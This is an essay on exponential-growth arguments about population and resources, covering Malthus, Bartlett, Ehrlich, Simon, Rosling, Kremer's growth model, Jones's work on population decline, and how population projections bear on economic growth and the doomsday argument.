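Logistic forecasts failed because nobody could tell from past totals where the ceiling was. According to an older argument, growth at a steady percentage must eventually pass any fixed ceiling, so its exact level doesn't matter. Critics often respond by citing projections that population will peak. The same projections are also cited in a separate dispute about whether economic growth can keep speeding up.

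### The argument from resources

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published the classic version of the argument from exponential growth in 1798. He found that the population of the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, had doubled in 25 years. He concluded that population, "when unchecked, goes on doubling itself every twenty-five years". Malthus thought food could at best increase by the same amount in each period. If both start at 1, after a century the population would be 16 and the food supply 5. He expected either hunger and disease or later marriage to stop a population from growing that far beyond its food.

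The American physicist Albert Bartlett turned the arithmetic into a lecture, which he gave more than 1,500 times. As Bartlett, in *The Essential Exponential!*, recalls, it opened by calling our failure to understand the exponential function humanity's greatest shortcoming. His main tool is a rule of thumb:

doubling time in years ≈ 70 ÷ percentage growth per year

In 1975 there were 4 billion people and the growth rate was 1.9 per cent, so the doubling time was about 37 years. Fifteen doublings would take about 550 years and give

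4 billion × 2^15 ≈ 131 trillion people

or, as Bartlett, in *Arithmetic, Population, and Energy*, puts it, one person per square metre of dry land outside Antarctica. At the 2026 growth rate of 0.83 per cent, reaching the same density would take nearly 1,200 years.

When growth is exponential, even a much larger limit is reached only a little later. In one of Bartlett's examples, bacteria that double every minute fill a bottle at noon. If they find three more bottles, they fill all four by 12:02. He also imagines an Earth made entirely of oil. The oil would last about 410 billion years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 342 years if use kept growing by 7 per cent a year.

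The argument assumes that growth continues at a steady percentage and that the limit stays fixed. If both premises are true, the conclusion is certain, but it is only that growth must stop, with no date given. Bartlett concluded that births and deaths would become equal, probably in much less than 550 years. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich used the arithmetic in the same way. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he extended a 37-year doubling time for 900 years, which gave about 100 people per square yard of the Earth's surface, and called the assumption of continued growth absurd.

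Ehrlich also made the much bolder claim that mass starvation was inevitable and that it was already too late to save many of the victims. Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve within about a decade, and that they did not. He also supported coercive sterilisation in India, where the government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977.

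The title of Demsas's column goes slightly too far. There were about 3.55 billion people in 1968, so a 37-year doubling time implied 7.1 billion in 2005, about 8 per cent more than the actual figure of about 6.6 billion. Ehrlich's worst mistake was about food. The world's population doubled in about 43 years instead of 37, without the famines he predicted, so falling fertility can't have been the main reason he was wrong.

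### Two replies that deny different premises

Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician famous for his talks on global statistics, argued that the population would not keep growing at a steady percentage rate. In *Factfulness* (2018), he warned against extending the population curve in a straight line and said it would level off at 10 to 12 billion by the end of the century. The economist Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, makes a similar argument on the site, citing falling fertility and the projected population peak.

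People who use projections against arguments from exponential growth are right that the population has not grown at a steady percentage. Bartlett answered this point in 1978, when a report suggested that the growth rate had fallen from 1.9 to 1.64 per cent. He said the lower rate would have the same effects, only a little later. That is true if the rate falls once and then stays constant, but if it keeps falling, the population may never double again. If growth declined evenly from 0.83 per cent in 2026 to zero in 2084, it would average about 0.4 per cent over 58 years, and the population would reach about 10.6 billion. The UN's medium variant is similar, with a peak of 10.3 billion.

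Rosling was too confident about when population growth would end. The year before his book appeared, the UN put the chance of world population peaking this century at 27 per cent. Later evidence gave his view more support, but the projections available to him didn't justify presenting the end of growth as settled.

The American economist Julian Simon often appears alongside Rosling and Roser, but his objection is different. In *Resources and Population*, he denies that the limit is fixed. Growing demand raises the price of a resource, which makes people search for new supplies and substitutes, and some of them succeed. He thinks this leaves humanity better off than if the shortage had never happened. As evidence, he cites the falling real prices of food and raw materials over the past two centuries. Econlib summarises his view as the claim that natural resources are practically infinite and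 that people are the scarce resource.

Simon's argument did not depend on a projected peak, and he distrusted long-range forecasts. In his chapter *What Will Future Population Growth Be?*, he cites falling fertility as proof that growth rates can go down, but calls the logistic curve "dangerously seductive" because it assumes that the population will level off. He guesses, while admitting he has no solid evidence, that fertility in rich countries will rise enough for their populations to grow again.

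However, he overstated how bad the forecasts were. As one example, he cited published figures for the world's population in 2000, which fell from 7.5 billion in 1969 to 5.4 billion in 1977. But the first came from the State Department, which cited the UN, and the second came from the Worldwatch Institute. The medium figure in the UN's own 1968 revision was 6.49 billion, only about 5 per cent too high.

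Simon's price evidence is better. In 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on the prices of five metals, and Simon won in 1990 because the prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen even though the world had gained nearly 900 million people. Metal prices swing widely, so one decade of them doesn't prove much. The two-century decline in prices is stronger evidence that people have so far found new supplies faster than they have used up old ones.

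Simon describes an indoor farm that can feed a thousand people from one acre, or about four square metres of floor per person, and says that builders could stack such farms "without practical limit". If the population reached one person per square metre of land, the farms would have to cover all the land four storeys high. After ten more doublings, which take less than 400 years at 1.9 per cent a year, they would need about 4,000 storeys. Simon's objection works well against a prediction of shortages in the next few decades, but it fails as a defence of steady growth over many centuries.

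### The argument from economic growth

People also have ideas, and an idea can help any number of people without being used up. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this in 1993. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, a larger population improves its technology faster:

growth rate of technology = g × N

where N is the population and g is a constant. The other half of the model comes from Malthus. Output is

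Y = A × N^α

where A is the level of technology. The exponent α is below one because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Whenever technology improves, the population grows until income per person, Y/N, is back at subsistence. This requires N^(1−α) to rise in proportion to A, so

growth rate of population = g × N ÷ (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. The larger population has more ideas, which support still more people, and the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, giving hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's curve.

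Kremer found that the growth rate had risen with population for most of history, using estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This fits the model, but four regions are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

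The basic model stops working once richer people no longer have more children. Kremer knew this, and in a fuller version of the model he let population growth slow at high incomes. The economist Charles Jones has examined what happens if the population then shrinks. *Baby Bust* (Gilson 2022) reports Jones's main result, that living standards stop rising if the population keeps declining.

Suppose each person produces the same number of ideas a year, living standards are proportional to the total stock of ideas, and the stock is now growing by 2 per cent a year. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, which is roughly what a fertility rate of 1.55 would cause, the person-years lived from now on will total only 100 times this year's number. The ideas produced in that time will add 100 × 2 per cent, or twice the present stock, so living standards will level off at three times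 today's level.

| Population | Living standards after 100 years (today = 1) | After 500 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 4.4 | about 300 | none |
| Constant | 3.0 | 11 | none |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3 |

The limit is lower if ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. In general, living standards can rise by a factor of

(1 + β × growth rate ÷ rate of decline)^(1/β)

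where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is 1 in the table. If it is 3, the factor is only 1.9.

Jones doesn't predict a collapse. He told Gilson that living standards in his model never fall, and that the slowdown is "not right around the corner". This fits the table, where the three populations differ far less after 100 years than after 500. Spears and Geruso are more worried. They argue that a smaller population would also have less room for specialisation and fewer people to share fixed costs, so average living standards could suffer.

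World output, like population, grew at an increasing rate for much of history, and some people extrapolate from that pattern to predict explosive economic growth this century. Sceptics reply that the acceleration depended on a growing population to supply new ideas. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s and will probably end, so they expect no return to accelerating growth.

One reply is that machines might do the work of researchers. Tom Davidson made this case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. In Kremer's model, extra output leads to extra people, who come up with more ideas. The link between output and population broke when families chose to have fewer children. If machines could do research, extra output could pay for more machines, and their ideas would make the next ones cheaper or better. The number of researchers, human and machine,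 could then rise quickly while the human population shrank. Other constraints, such as energy or the time that experiments take, might still limit growth.

The sceptics are right that births are unlikely to restart the old acceleration. But population projections don't predict what machines will be able to do, and Gilson reports that Jones himself counts artificial intelligence among the unknowns. Even without machines, the number of researchers doesn't have to peak when the population does. If, over 70 years, the population shrank by 1 per cent a year and the share of people doing research doubled, there would be about as many researchers at the end as at the start.

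### Choices, limits and other kinds of growth

Malthus expected populations to grow fastest where food was plentiful, as in the America of his time. Today the best-fed countries mostly have the lowest fertility rates. The American rate was 1.6 in 2020, according to Gilson. The worldwide fall in fertility is therefore unlikely to be a sign that people are running out of food. Most of it seems to reflect what families want and can choose, although housing costs and long working hours limit those choices.

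This weakens the claim that growth will end in famine, but it does not show that the Earth can support 10 billion people indefinitely. A population could stop growing by choice and still use up its soil or groundwater. People can also change their minds about family size, whereas a physical limit would apply regardless of what they wanted.

Bartlett's main concern was the growth of consumption, which can continue after population growth has ended. If a resource would last L years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a yearly rate k, it lasts

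ln(1 + k × L) ÷ k

years. Take a resource that would last 300 years at present use. If the population grows by 0.83 per cent a year and use per person by 2 per cent, it lasts about 80 years. If the population stops growing today and use per person still rises by 2 per cent, it lasts 97. Ending population growth adds only 17 years. A projected peak is therefore a weak answer to someone worried about rising consumption. The better answers are that use per person may stop growing, or that people may find a substitute.

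Substitution can also end exponential growth in the use of one resource long before it runs out. According to Bartlett, American coal production grew by almost 7 per cent a year from 1860 to 1910, then stayed roughly level for 60 years because oil and gas met the growing demand for energy. The levelling off of coal production therefore did not mean that energy use had stopped growing.

For the same reason, slower population growth is evidence about some kinds of growth and not others. It is strong evidence about the future number of schoolchildren, because births determine both. It is some evidence about the number of new ideas for as long as people produce most of them, but almost no evidence about how fast a technology will improve if that depends mainly on investment or on earlier technology.

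Bartlett, who defended arguments from exponential growth, also made oil forecasts that proved wrong. In 1998 he expected world oil production to peak in about 2004, and described American production as in permanent decline since its 1970 peak. World production kept rising after 2004, and American production passed its 1970 level in 2018. He was right that neither can grow for ever, but he couldn't work out the date of the peak from the arithmetic of exponential growth.

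### Growth, peak and plateau

People who cite population projections in these disputes often fail to distinguish three claims: that growth at the old rate has ended, that the population will peak this century, and that it will settle at 10 to 12 billion.

Growth at the old rate has almost certainly ended, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on projections. The growth rate has been falling for six decades, so it is wrong to describe the world's population as still growing exponentially. Spears and Geruso note that yearly births peaked in 2014. Returning to 2.2 per cent growth would take about 246 million births a year at present death rates, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

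World population will probably peak this century. The UN puts the chance at 80 per cent, and the other main forecasters also project a peak. Spears and Geruso cite another forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300, although the model behind it was fitted to only a few decades of low fertility.

Forecasters have dropped projected population peaks before. Simon's chapter *What Will Future Population Growth Be?* notes that in 1989 the US Census Bureau expected the American population to peak at 302 million in 2038. By 1992 the Bureau projected 383 million for 2050, with no peak. The population passed 302 million in about 2008. The projected world peak seems more reliable than that one was, because immigration can't add to the world total, but it still depends on fertility continuing to fall in Africa and not recovering strongly elsewhere.

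The record gives very little support to the idea that the population will settle at 10 to 12 billion. Forecasters got that plateau by assuming that fertility would settle at replacement. *Population Forecasts*, an online text from the 1990s or later, says that most of them assumed this "for reasons that are not at all clear".

Spears and Geruso know of no force that would hold the world's average fertility at two children per woman. Families can choose only how many children they have themselves. The UN's medium variant has no lasting plateau either, since its population is already shrinking slowly by 2100. People who answer arguments from exponential growth by saying that the population will "stabilise" at about 10 billion are therefore claiming more than the projections show.

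Far more people would live over the long run if the population plateaued than if it declined. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates humanity's possible future with stick figures that each stand for 10 billion lives. If the population stayed at 10 billion for the next 500 million years, he would need about five million figures. Spears and Geruso calculate that he would need only two or three if world fertility settled between 1.0 and 1.8. They don't expect such a decline to continue unchanged until only two people were left.

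The choice of projection also affects the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed in the 1980s. It treats a person's place in the order of all human births as a random draw. On that assumption, there is a 95 per cent chance that someone alive today is not among the first 5 per cent of people who will ever be born. Spears and Geruso put the number of births so far at about 120 billion, so the total would probably be less than 2.4 trillion, with at most 2.28 trillion still to come. Many philosophers reject the random-draw assumption, but even those who accept it need a population projection to estimate how long those births would take. With a plateau of 10 billion people who live to 80, there would be 125 million births a year, and humanity would reach the limit in about 18,000 years. With growth of 0.83 per cent a year, it would reach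 the limit in about 600 years. If fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, there would be fewer than 30 billion more births, so humanity would never come near the limit and the argument would not give a date for its end.
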